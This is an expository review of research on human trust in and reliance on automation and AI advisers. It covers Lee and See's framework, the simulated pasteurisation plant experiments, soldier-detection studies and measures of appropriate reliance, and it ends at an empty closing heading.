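# Human uncertainty and trust in autonomous machines that share a decision

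## Trust, uncertainty and reliance: the terms and a standard for judging them

Research on human trust in autonomous machines examines how people decide when to rely on a machine that does part of their work or advises them on a choice. The machines range from autopilots and factory controllers to robots and AI systems, and the researchers come mostly from psychology, engineering and computer science. Much of the early work was on how to make people trust machines more. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that interest in the harder problem of matching trust to what a machine can do grew slowly from the late 1980s and rose sharply only after about 2012.

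Suppose a navigation app shows a driver on the way to work a route that leaves the motorway at the next exit and saves six minutes. The driver, who knows the road, thinks the queue ahead will clear. They are unsure of their own judgement, because the queue usually clears at this hour but might not today. They are also unsure of the app's output, because it often finds a faster road, but last week they followed its route and got stuck behind a tractor. These uncertainties are separate, since a driver can know the app's record perfectly and have little idea how good their own guesses about traffic are. The choice depends on both, because the driver has to judge whether they or the app is more likely to be right.

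### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Most researchers in the field use the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. A driver has little need of trust if they have the whole day free, which leaves them hardly vulnerable to a wrong turn, or if they can see the entire road ahead, which removes the uncertainty.

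Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to run a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The driver believes that the app has been right on most mornings. This belief produces a favourable attitude towards the app, which is trust. That attitude leads the driver to intend to take the exit, and taking it is reliance.

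A person can trust a machine and still not rely on it. The driver may trust the app but notice the exit too late, or may decide that crossing two lanes of heavy traffic is not worth it to save six minutes. Workload and self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task, also affect whether they rely on the machine. People can also rely on a machine they don't trust. A stranger in town may follow an app they think is poor because they have no other guide. Researchers interested in both trust and reliance therefore have to measure both.

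Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, object that this scheme omits a core part of Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, people's belief that they control what they are doing. The objection seems fair, since a driver who feels certain of being able to take back the wheel may let a car steer itself with only modest trust in it. But the objection is only that the scheme is incomplete, and if anything it gives a further reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

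### How trust fits the machine

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and machine in several ways. The first is calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. If the app finds the faster road on 80 mornings in 100, a driver who expects it to do so on 95 overtrusts it. A driver who expects 50 distrusts it, which for Lee and See means trusting it less than its capability warrants.

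A person whose trust is well calibrated on average can still misjudge when to rely on a machine. Suppose a navigation app is right 95% of the time on motorways and 60% of the time in the old town, and a driver uses it equally in both. The driver expects it to be right 80% of the time on motorways and 75% in town. The driver's average expectation of 77.5% is correct, but trust differs by only 5 points between the two settings while the app's accuracy differs by 35. Lee and See call this poor resolution, in which a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust.

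Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part or state of the machine. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part separately, so a driver may trust the app's routes but not its arrival times. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes with the machine's present state and falls, for instance, when the phone loses its signal. The trust of the crew on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lacked this temporal specificity. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their trust may well have suited the system when it was working normally.

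Lee and See describe the behaviour that follows from trust that does not fit the machine with two terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced in 1997. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, as the *Royal Majesty*'s crew did. Disuse is rejecting a machine that would help, and Lee and See's example is the operators in some paper mills who refused to work with automated controllers. Overtrust makes misuse more likely and distrust makes disuse more likely, but neither is certain, because many things can intervene between attitude and behaviour.

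Overtrust is also different from a trusting character. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They tentatively suggest that this is because trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what the machine does.

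Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest. Performance is what the machine does, such as how often the app has saved or lost the driver time in the morning. Process is how it works, for example that it estimates speeds from the phones of drivers already on the road. A driver who knew this would understand why it does badly on an empty lane. Purpose is why its designers built it. An app meant to spread traffic evenly over a town may serve the town well and this driver badly, even if it works as designed. People also infer one kind from another, for example by guessing at the process from the performance. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these kinds of information, but it is fragile when it rests on performance alone, because a run of failures removes its only support.

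### A standard for appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting a machine's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for its measurements. The definition can't guide a decision, because nobody knows at the time whether the advice is correct. The driver at the exit can only judge who is more likely to be right this time. A workable standard is therefore to follow the machine when it is more likely than the person to be right in the case at hand, and otherwise to follow one's own judgment. A choice that meets this standard can still turn out badly.

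A person and a machine can be right more often together than either is alone if the person follows the machine only when unsure. Researchers call this complementary performance. Suppose that a machine is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person is sure. The person is sure in half of the cases and right in 90% of them, but right in only 50% of the rest, which averages to 70%. If they keep their own answer when sure and follow the machine otherwise, they are right in 90% of one half and 80% of the other, or 85% overall.

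The person could instead be right only 75% of the time when sure and 65% when unsure, while still being right 70% of the time overall and feeling sure in half the cases. The same rule would then yield 75% on the sure half and 80% on the unsure half, or 77.5% overall, so the person would do better to follow the machine every time.

In general, if the person feels sure in a share *s* of cases and is then right with probability *p*, and the machine is right with probability *m*, the rule gains *s*(*p* − *m*) over always following the machine. That is a gain of 5 percentage points in the first case and a loss of 2.5 in the second. The calculation assumes that the machine is equally accurate whether or not the person feels sure, which will often be untrue. If the machine is right on 90% of the cases where the first person feels sure and 70% of the rest, the rule gives 80%, the same as always following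 the machine. If those two figures are swapped, the rule gives 90%.

In both versions, the person can know that the machine is right 80% of the time, so misjudged trust does not explain the lower scores. The person's own feeling of sureness does. When that feeling hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, the person gains less by using it. Someone who knew that they were right only 75% of the time when sure would follow the machine and score 80%, not 85%. Someone who believed the figure was 90% when it was 75% would lose a further 2.5 points. Calibrated trust does not produce appropriate reliance unless the person's self-confidence is calibrated as well.

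Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested how people fare in practice, under conditions close to these, in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants judged the direction in which dots moved on a screen, stated their confidence, saw the answer and confidence of an artificial adviser, and then gave a final answer. Each participant received advice from seven advisers, one of them 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and the adviser's in advance. With the better adviser, participants gained 17 points over their unaided answers but still finished 4 points below the adviser, so, like the second person in the example, they would have done better to copy it.

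Overconfidence was part of the problem. In the first experiment, participants estimated their chance of being right at 69% on average but were right 46% of the time. Telling people their own record in the second experiment narrowed the gap to 63% against 47%. People whose confidence tracked their correctness more closely also made better use of advice. But Zonca and colleagues do not think ignorance explains the poor use of advice, since the people they informed weighed it about as badly overall as those they did not. People gave their own judgement too much weight by default, and they were slow to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to their decisions on particular trials.

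Ma and colleagues tested whether training in self-confidence can correct how people rely on advice. Their participants read short profiles of people and guessed whether each earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was right on 75% of the profiles. In a first study of 94 people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly made more wrong final decisions, both when the advice was wrong (a rank correlation of 0.34) and when it was right (0.40). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who is bad at the task will do badly both at matching confidence to accuracy and at making final decisions.

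In a later, more informative study of 117 people, about half first practised with feedback that showed whether their confidence had matched their correctness. They then rejected good advice less often than the untrained group, but did not follow bad advice any less often. Only the trained group finished with higher accuracy than the model's 75%. However, practice had also raised their unaided accuracy to 78%, already above the model's, and the groups did not differ significantly when only cases of initial disagreement between person and model were compared. The training therefore improved people's decisions, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better reliance on the model.

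The trained group did change in one way that the standard would predict, by siding more often with the more confident party in disagreements. This helped when the model's stated confidence, the number it attached to its answer, was high for right answers and low for wrong ones. When the number was misleading, the trained group made more errors than the untrained group. The machine's confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones too, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents evidence that people decide better with an AI whose confidence does this.

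### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods for measuring it into questionnaires, observations of behaviour and physiological signals. Questionnaires are the cheapest. In a common one, people rate twelve items from 1 to 7 and researchers average the ratings into a single trust score, as in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a validation of the scale for AI. A single score for a whole system may show that one group trusts it more than another, but it cannot show resolution or functional specificity. It can show calibration only alongside a separate measure of how well the machine performs.

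Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not avoid this problem. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their chosen system more also tended to say that their trust matched its performance. Rehman calls this perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration. Another of Ma and colleagues' studies gives reason to expect a difference. Participants who had no help in calibrating their self-confidence had the worst-calibrated confidence, but they rated it as more appropriate than did the two groups whose calibration the researchers had improved.

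Behaviour is more reliable evidence, provided researchers measure the right behaviour. In the usual experiment, a person answers alone, sees the machine's answer and then decides. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies of appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and recorded which measures the studies used.

| Measure | What researchers count | Studies using it, of 22 |
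|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final decisions that are correct | 16 |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the machine's advice | 8 |
| Switching | Changes from one's own answer to the machine's | 8 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong final decisions among cases with wrong advice | 13 |
| Under-reliance | Wrong final decisions among cases with right advice | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice | 10 |
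| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice | 9 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final decisions where person and machine first differed | 5 |

Where the answer is a number and not a choice, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice.

Rates of agreement and switching don't measure whether it was wise to agree or switch. Someone who copies an 80% accurate machine without reading the question scores 100% on agreement. Counts of over-reliance and under-reliance take correctness into account, but they also need careful interpretation. Suppose the person who reached 85% makes mistakes independently of the machine within each half of the cases. When the machine is wrong, this person's final answer is also wrong 55% of the time, because they adopt all its errors in the half where they are unsure. The usual count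 would record heavy over-reliance. But their own answers in that half were right only half the time, so following the machine was the better policy. Measures based on outcomes will therefore include mistakes that people had no means of avoiding.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust do not show whether reliance is appropriate, and that the field has not settled on a measure that does. Of the 22 studies, ten compare only the final decision with the advice, ten measure whether people corrected their own errors and resisted the machine's, and two measure whether the machine's influence did good or harm. The evidence is also narrow, since 20 of the studies used novices, often crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most used tasks with one known right answer, so they do not show how to score reliance on a system that writes text or code.

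The review found little work on how reliance develops with use, though trust clearly changes. Walker and colleagues describe a road study of 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The drivers read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Over time, they stopped taking into account limitations of the system that they had read about but never encountered on the road.

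## The simulated pasteurisation plant: trust set against self-confidence

Some of the earliest experiments on trust in machines tracked people's trust over many hours of use in a simulated dairy plant. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two of these experiments. Lee and Moray used a similar plant for papers published in 1992 and 1994. Researchers still test a rule from the 1994 paper, that people hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

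In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee, who is not the Lee who worked with Moray, rebuilt Muir and Moray's simulated plant to repeat their work. Raw milk runs into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat and returns cooler milk to the start. Hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the first vat, because the plant shuts down if that vat runs dry. The operator always sets the heater by hand, but can either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch to an automatic controller, which matches the pump's flow to the incoming milk.

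The experimenters made the pump unreliable on purpose. In Jieun Lee's version, it could deliver 10% more than the requested flow or miss the request by a random amount. The display could show the wrong flow in the same two ways, even when the pump worked properly. By crossing three states of the pump with three states of the display, the experimenters could separate a faulty pump from a faulty display. After each run, operators marked on a line how much they trusted the pump and answered similar questions about its competence, predictability and dependability.

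Lee and Moray used larger faults. The average error was 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% of the setting, according to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), which adapted Lee and Moray's work for fighter pilots. Operators rated their trust from 1 to 10. In the later experiments, they also rated their self-confidence in running the plant by hand, and they could choose manual or automatic control for three parts of the plant.

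### What lowered trust

Muir and Moray's operators based their trust mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This reaction can be reasonable, because a harmless error can still be evidence of how a machine will behave under harder conditions.

The kind of error mattered as well as its size. Lee and See report that a small error with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. An operator whose pump always delivers 10% too much can get 50 litres a second by asking for about 45, but can't correct a random error this way.

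Operators' distrust of a faulty part spread little to the rest of the plant. When one function of a pump worked badly, Muir and Moray's operators also lost trust in the pump's other function, but not in independent components of the same plant. Lee and Moray likewise found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers. This trust had high functional specificity, as defined earlier. That suited a plant whose controllers failed independently, but it would have been a mistake if the controllers had all depended on one faulty sensor.

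Jieun Lee's replication supports only part of this account. Twelve male students took part, but the analysis excludes three who let the plant crash. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that showed random errors, but errors in the pump had no significant effect on trust. Because there were only nine operators, and some could not identify the errors, this is weak evidence that pump errors do not affect trust.

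The studies differed more in how much people used the machine. Jieun Lee's operators ran the pump automatically 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original. Jieun Lee suggests, among other explanations, that people had grown used to automation in the intervening decades, and that the students found manual control hard and had little confidence in their ability to do it. The rebuilt plant also used different default values, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

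The two experiments also gave different results on what trust is based on as people gain experience. Muir and Moray found that faith in the pump's future behaviour best predicted trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. In the replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), dependability was the best predictor throughout. Neither result deserves much weight, because people who rated the pump highly on one of these qualities tended to rate it highly on the others, and regression separates the effects of such ratings poorly in so small a group.

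### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) predicted whether operators would choose manual or automatic control by subtracting their self-confidence from their trust in the controller. For example, an operator who rates their trust in the pump's controller at 6 out of 10 has a reason to run the pump by hand if their self-confidence is 8, and a reason to leave it to the controller if their self-confidence is 4. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, and those with the opposite ratings leaned towards automatic control.

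This comparison is close to the standard for appropriate reliance, but it depends on the operator's beliefs about the machine and themselves, and either belief can be wrong. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the machine's performance was based on the participant's own and was exactly as good, yet people still had more confidence in themselves. Someone with that bias will choose manual control over an equally good machine, and may do so even when the machine is somewhat better.

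Other work reviewed by Lee and See fits the rule. When a car's navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Those in the familiar city were more confident of finding their own way.

The rule loses some information because it uses only the difference between trust and self-confidence. An operator who rates both the machine and themselves at 9 gets the same score as one who rates both at 2, although the second has much more reason to worry. Lee and See mention a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, put drivers in a double bind and increased their workload. The equation built on the rule also gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, but Raeth and Reising point out that the two may not always balance.

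### How quickly trust and reliance change

Lee and Moray also measured how trust moves from one trial to the next. Their 1992 equation, as Raeth and Reising reproduce it, comes to:

*T*(t) = 0.570 *T*(t−1) − 0.740 *F*(t) + 0.296 *F*(t−1) + 0.062 *P*(t) − 0.013 *P*(t−1)

*T* is trust on the scale from 1 to 10. *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 1 for a 15% error to 4 for a 35% error, and *P* is performance as a percentage of the best possible. Each step from t−1 to t covers six minutes. The first term carries 57% of the previous trust level over to the next step, which gives trust inertia. Moray told Raeth and Reising that including values from two or three steps back did not improve the fit.

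A second equation, from the 1994 paper, predicts how much an operator uses the automatic controller. It adds a share of their previous use, a multiple of the amount by which their trust exceeds their self-confidence, a constant for their general bias towards or against automation, and a random term. Because previous use is included, reliance adjusts gradually when trust or self-confidence changes.

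The numbers below are illustrative. An operator's trust starts at 8, with the plant running at about 70% of its best. In trial 1, a 20% fault (code 2) appears and performance drops by 10 points. The trust columns follow from the 1992 equation. The last two columns assume that the fault persists and use invented weights. In these columns, automatic use is 0.6 times its previous value, plus 5 times the difference between trust and self-confidence (trust minus self-confidence), plus 20.

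| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault persists | Automatic use, self-confidence 6 | Automatic use, self-confidence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.0 | 8.0 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 65% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 56% | 81% |
| 3 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 49% | 74% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 41% | 66% |

A fault that lasts one trial causes most of the loss of trust immediately, and from trial 2 onwards the remaining loss shrinks by 43% with each trial. If the fault persists, trust settles near 4.8. About two thirds of that fall in trust happens in trial 1, but only about a quarter of the eventual fall in use does, so an operator may keep using a controller for some time after losing trust in it. In the long run, the more self-confident operator uses the controller 35% of the time and the less self-confident one 60%, although both trust it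 equally.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation behind these papers, John Lee (1992) found that the model of use accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. These high figures don't show how much trust and self-confidence contribute, because the model also includes what each operator did in the previous trial and their general bias towards manual or automatic control. Someone who ran the pump by hand six minutes ago will probably still be doing so, whatever their trust and self-confidence ratings, and a model can explain a good deal of the variance from past behaviour alone.

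The trust equation also makes recovery look too easy. In the table, trust returns almost to 8 within half an hour of a brief fault. Lee and See report that in the 1992 experiment trust did not recover fully when the machine's reliability improved. They suggest this may be partly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how the controller was performing.

### Why an unused machine cannot earn trust

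Operators can see how well an automatic pump controller works only while it is running the pump. Those who distrust it and switch to manual control get no further evidence about it, so their trust has little chance to recover, while those who leave it on see it work and can come to trust it more. Lee and See call this a closed loop, in which trust affects reliance, reliance affects what the person observes, and those observations affect trust.

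Suppose two operators both rate their own ability at 5, and the controller is very good. One starts with a trust of 5.1 and the other with 4.9. If each follows the higher rating, the first switches the controller on, watches it do well and soon trusts it at 8. The second runs the pump by hand and still trusts the controller at 4.9 a week later. Manual practice may even widen the gap, since Jieun Lee cites a 2016 study in which people's self-confidence grew as they used manual control. Lee and See think that small initial differences, amplified in this way, may explain why people differ so much in their trust in the same machine.

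The replication gives the idea some indirect support. Of the nine operators in the analysis, three used only manual control of the pump and three used only automatic control. But most of the twelve students chose automatic control from the start of training and kept to it, so the split may reflect how they first judged the task more than a gradual divergence.

The loop can also keep trust too high. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted a machine, the less they monitored it. They were therefore less likely to notice its occasional faults, and Lee and See suggest that trust may keep growing despite these faults.

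The strength of the loop depends on the machine. A navigation app displays its route even when the driver ignores it, so a sceptical driver can compare its predictions with their own journey, whereas a pump controller that is switched off displays nothing comparable. Lee and See make this distinction between machines that supply information and machines that carry out actions. It suggests that showing people what the machine would have done could remedy distrust, though the plant experiments did not test this.

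### The same controller presented as a person

Lee and See describe a 2000 experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan used another simulated pasteurisation plant to test whether people decide to hand over the pump to a machine in much the same way as to a colleague. Some operators could delegate the pump to an automatic controller. Others believed they could delegate it to another operator, but the same controller actually ran it.

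Trust developed similarly in both conditions and dropped quickly when the controller's performance declined. The decision to delegate was more closely related to trust when people thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, they were also more likely to hand over the pump if they believed others saw them as less trustworthy. This belief had no bearing on delegation to the machine.

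Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel solely responsible for the result when they work with a machine, but feel they share responsibility when they work with a person. This is plausible, but the experiment varied only operators' beliefs about their partner and did not vary responsibility separately. The result does show that operators can base the decision to delegate on different reasons even when their partner behaves the same way.

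### Later tests of the rule

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the rule in three experiments in which people chose when to use a machine. In the first, they did two tasks at once in a simulated warehouse. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the machine more, as Lee and Moray would have predicted. Making the work harder did not change how much people used the machine, but it did not change their self-confidence either, so this result gives no reason to reject the rule.

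In the second experiment, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. This time, their use of the machine did differ between the easiest and hardest levels. Trust and self-confidence were again related to use, but Patton measured them only at the end, so he could not tell whether they had changed with difficulty. In the third experiment, which used the same task, perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence both influenced use. So someone may switch on a machine because they feel overloaded, even if they believe they could do the job better with more time.

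Patton also reviewed earlier studies and concluded that trust and dependence, Patton's word for reliance, are not strongly correlated. Patton argues that researchers should not use one as a measure of the other, as they often do. Muir and Moray, however, found a high correlation between trust in the pump and use of it. Jieun Lee's replication found a correlation of only 0.31. That figure comes from 324 runs by the same nine people, so it is much less precise than a figure from 324 independent runs would be.

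Trust can correlate only weakly with reliance even if Lee and Moray's rule holds. Suppose that trust minus self-confidence completely determines reliance, and that the two ratings vary equally from person to person. If the ratings are unrelated, the correlation between trust and reliance will be 1/√2, or about 0.71. If people who trust machines also tend to be confident in themselves, it will be lower. The general formula is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between trust and self-confidence, so a ρ of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.5. Workload and inertia would reduce it further. Researchers who measure only trust should therefore expect to predict reliance rather poorly.

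It is also uncertain whether trust leads people to depend on a machine or dependence leads them to trust it. Patton notes that Sheridan suggested in 1989 that dependence leads to trust, because people want to trust what they depend on. This could also produce a correlation between the two.

### Does trust follow reliability?

If trust follows perceived competence, it should rise as a machine improves and fall as it gets worse. Rittenberg and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a machine whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials. Trust fell in both groups, but people's accuracy still rose and fell with the machine's reliability, which suggests that they kept using its advice.

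Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance directly in a similar experiment. Online participants saw a picture made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and judged which colour had more squares. They then saw the machine's answer and could change their own. After every 50 trials, the machine's reliability rose by 10 percentage points for one group of 40 people and fell by the same amount for another. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

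Trust did not change significantly in either group, and the groups did not differ. Holland and colleagues measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the machine's answer. Reliance, however, rose by about 2 percentage points per block of trials with the improving machine and fell by about 3 with the worsening one. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Over the whole session, reliance changed by only about 10 to 15 points, while the machine's reliability changed by 50.

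These participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they had little evidence of the machine's accuracy. Their best clue was how often it agreed with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a perfect machine on 70% of trials and with a randomly guessing machine on 50%. That difference is noticeable over hundreds of trials but hard to detect in a few dozen.

Lack of feedback is not the whole explanation. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a similar task with 80 people and told them the right answer after every trial. Their trust still did not follow changes in the machine's reliability. Trust was higher throughout among those who had started with the reliable version, even after its accuracy fell to chance. This agrees with an older finding in Lee and See's review that people trust a machine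 less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves.

Holland and Neyedli infer from the accuracy of people's answers that people kept relying on the machine, and they see signs of complacency, but accuracy can't show whether reliance changed. A person who takes the machine's answer on every second trial will become more or less accurate as the machine does, without changing their behaviour. The same objection applies to the accuracy results of Rittenberg and colleagues. Only the 2024 experiment by Holland and colleagues shows reliance changing with the machine's reliability, and the change was slight.

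The colour studies therefore conflict with the plant experiments on whether trust follows reliability, and to some extent with one another. In Lee and Moray's work, trust fell with a fault and partly recovered afterwards. In the colour tasks, it either declined whatever the machine did or stayed the same. One likely reason is that a pump that misses its setting by 20% is visibly malfunctioning, while a colour-judging aid whose accuracy drops from 80% to 70% only errs somewhat more often. The aids also gave answers without indicating how likely each was to be correct, which might have helped people learn from each trial. But a gradual change can't fully account for the 2025 result, since by the last block half the advice was wrong and participants could see it. They may have moved the trust slider with little thought after rating the machine so many times, or they may have formed an opinion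 early and stopped revising it. The best evidence that trust follows a machine's performance comes from trained operators who watched a particular controller develop an obvious fault.

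## After seeing a machine err: soldier detection and forecasting

Operators in the pasteurisation plant formed their trust over hours of work with one pump. People often have no such experience with a machine, so they start from what they assume about machines in general. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, studied what happens to those assumptions when the machine makes mistakes.

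### The camouflaged soldier

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. Telling them why it might err increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

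*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the task as the researchers ran it in closely related experiments. Each student saw about 200 slides for three quarters of a second each, and about half contained a soldier. The aid, which the researchers called a contrast detector, supposedly scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human. It then displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

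Before starting, some students learned that they would see the detector's answers, and others that they would see a previous participant's. The instructions warned both groups that their aid was not perfect. Students still expected the detector to make only about 14 errors in 200 slides, compared with 46 for the human. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors, which would disappoint students if the aid were the detector but pleasantly surprise them if it were a human.

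A simple calculation shows how much the effect of one error can depend on the starting expectation. Suppose a student thinks there is a 90% chance that the detector errs on only 2% of slides and a 10% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. The student then expects it to be right 93% of the time, as the real students did. After a single error, the chance that the detector is just guessing rises from 10% to 74%, and its expected accuracy falls to 63%. Now suppose the student thinks there is a 90% chance that a human aid errs on 20% of slides and a 10% chance that the aid is just guessing. The expected accuracy starts at 77%, which also matches the experiment, and falls only to 73% after one error.

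A steep fall in trust after a machine's first error can therefore be reasonable. Distrust is much harder to defend at the end of the session, because on these assumptions a detector with 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones was almost certainly not guessing. The distrust of reliable aids in the 2003 studies looks like a first reaction that participants should have revised as they saw more evidence.

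Lee and See's distinction between performance and process helps make sense of the explanation's effect. Someone who knows that the detector looks for contrasts can guess that a dark tree trunk might fool it, so an error no longer suggests that the whole device is broken. But people can't tell from the explanation how often such errors happen, and it could apply equally well to a bad detector. The explanation would improve reliance if it helped people spot the slides on which the detector was likely to fail. In the 2003 studies it raised reliance even where trust was unwarranted, so people seem to have taken it at least partly as general reassurance.

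### Misuse on one measure, disuse on another

In a companion study described in the 2001 report, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The researchers told each group that the detector was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students' probability of error was .27 when the detector was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and .13 when it was right, which they counted as disuse. Misuse exceeded disuse at all three levels of reliability.

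Like other counts of over-reliance, the .27 can include errors people made by sensibly following the machine. The two probabilities also apply to different numbers of slides. With a good detector, people have few chances for misuse and many for disuse. The table applies .27 and .13 to 200 slides at each level.

| Detector's accuracy | Errors after wrong advice | Errors after right advice | Person's total errors | Detector's own errors |
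|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 16 | 37 | 80 |
| 75% | 14 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| 90% | 5 | 23 | 29 | 20 |

On these numbers, misuse causes more errors than disuse only if the detector is right less than 67.5% of the time. With the 90% detector, people would make far more errors by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice, and would do better to copy the detector every time. The table is a rough guide because it treats the probabilities as plain error rates that stay the same at every level of accuracy, while the researchers estimated them from answers and confidence ratings using signal detection theory. It does show that a higher probability of misuse (.27) than of disuse (.13) is poor evidence that people generally rely on machines too much.

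Other experiments in the same report found plain disuse. Students answered each slide alone, rated their confidence and only then saw the detector's answer. Afterwards they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students whose feedback showed that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

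Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between these results to timing. When the machine's answer comes first, people may use it as a shortcut in place of their own search, a habit that Mosier and Skitka named automation bias. People who have already answered have no use for the shortcut. Timing may well be part of the explanation, but the experiments also measured different things, and a person can sensibly welcome a hint from a machine without wanting it to replace them. In the companion study, the detector's answer was one more piece of evidence on each slide, while in the others, students had to hand the result over entirely or not at all.

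Students also lost little money by refusing the detector. A student who is wrong on 20% of slides and turns down a detector that is wrong on 10% gives up one correct decision in ten on average, or 50 cents. In one experiment, where the feedback showed that student and aid were about equally accurate, 71% of those who relied on themselves said that switching would not earn them more. Others felt that a reward should depend on their own work, a reason that 44% gave when the aid was human and 17% when it was automated. In another experiment, nearly a quarter said they trusted the detector less than themselves, which matches Lee and Moray's rule.

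In a later experiment by the same group, feedback showing that the detector outperformed the participants reduced disuse, whether they received it after each slide or at the end. This is compatible with the loss of trust in the 2003 studies, because people who notice only the machine's errors have nothing to compare them with. Seeing a count of their own errors alongside the machine's gives them that comparison and also corrects any inflated opinion of their own performance.

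Telling people in advance how reliable a machine is has had mixed results. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people an aid meant to prevent soldiers from firing on their own side. Such an aid identifies friendly forces by their transponders and labels everything else "unknown", which may include enemies, civilians and friends with broken transponders. How readily a soldier should treat an unknown target as hostile depends on how reliably "unknown" means hostile, and the experimenters varied this reliability. The half of the participants who knew the reliability adjusted their readiness more appropriately than the half who did not.

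Yet the students in Dzindolet's companion study also knew their detector's accuracy, and those with a 90% detector showed the same pattern as those with a 60% one. The 2001 report suggests that this information, given only at the start, might have had more effect if repeated on every slide. The combat participants each worked with several levels of reliability, which may also have made the differences easier to notice. The combat experiment had only 12 people in each half, so its evidence that disclosure helps is promising but tentative.

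### Choosing the worse forecaster

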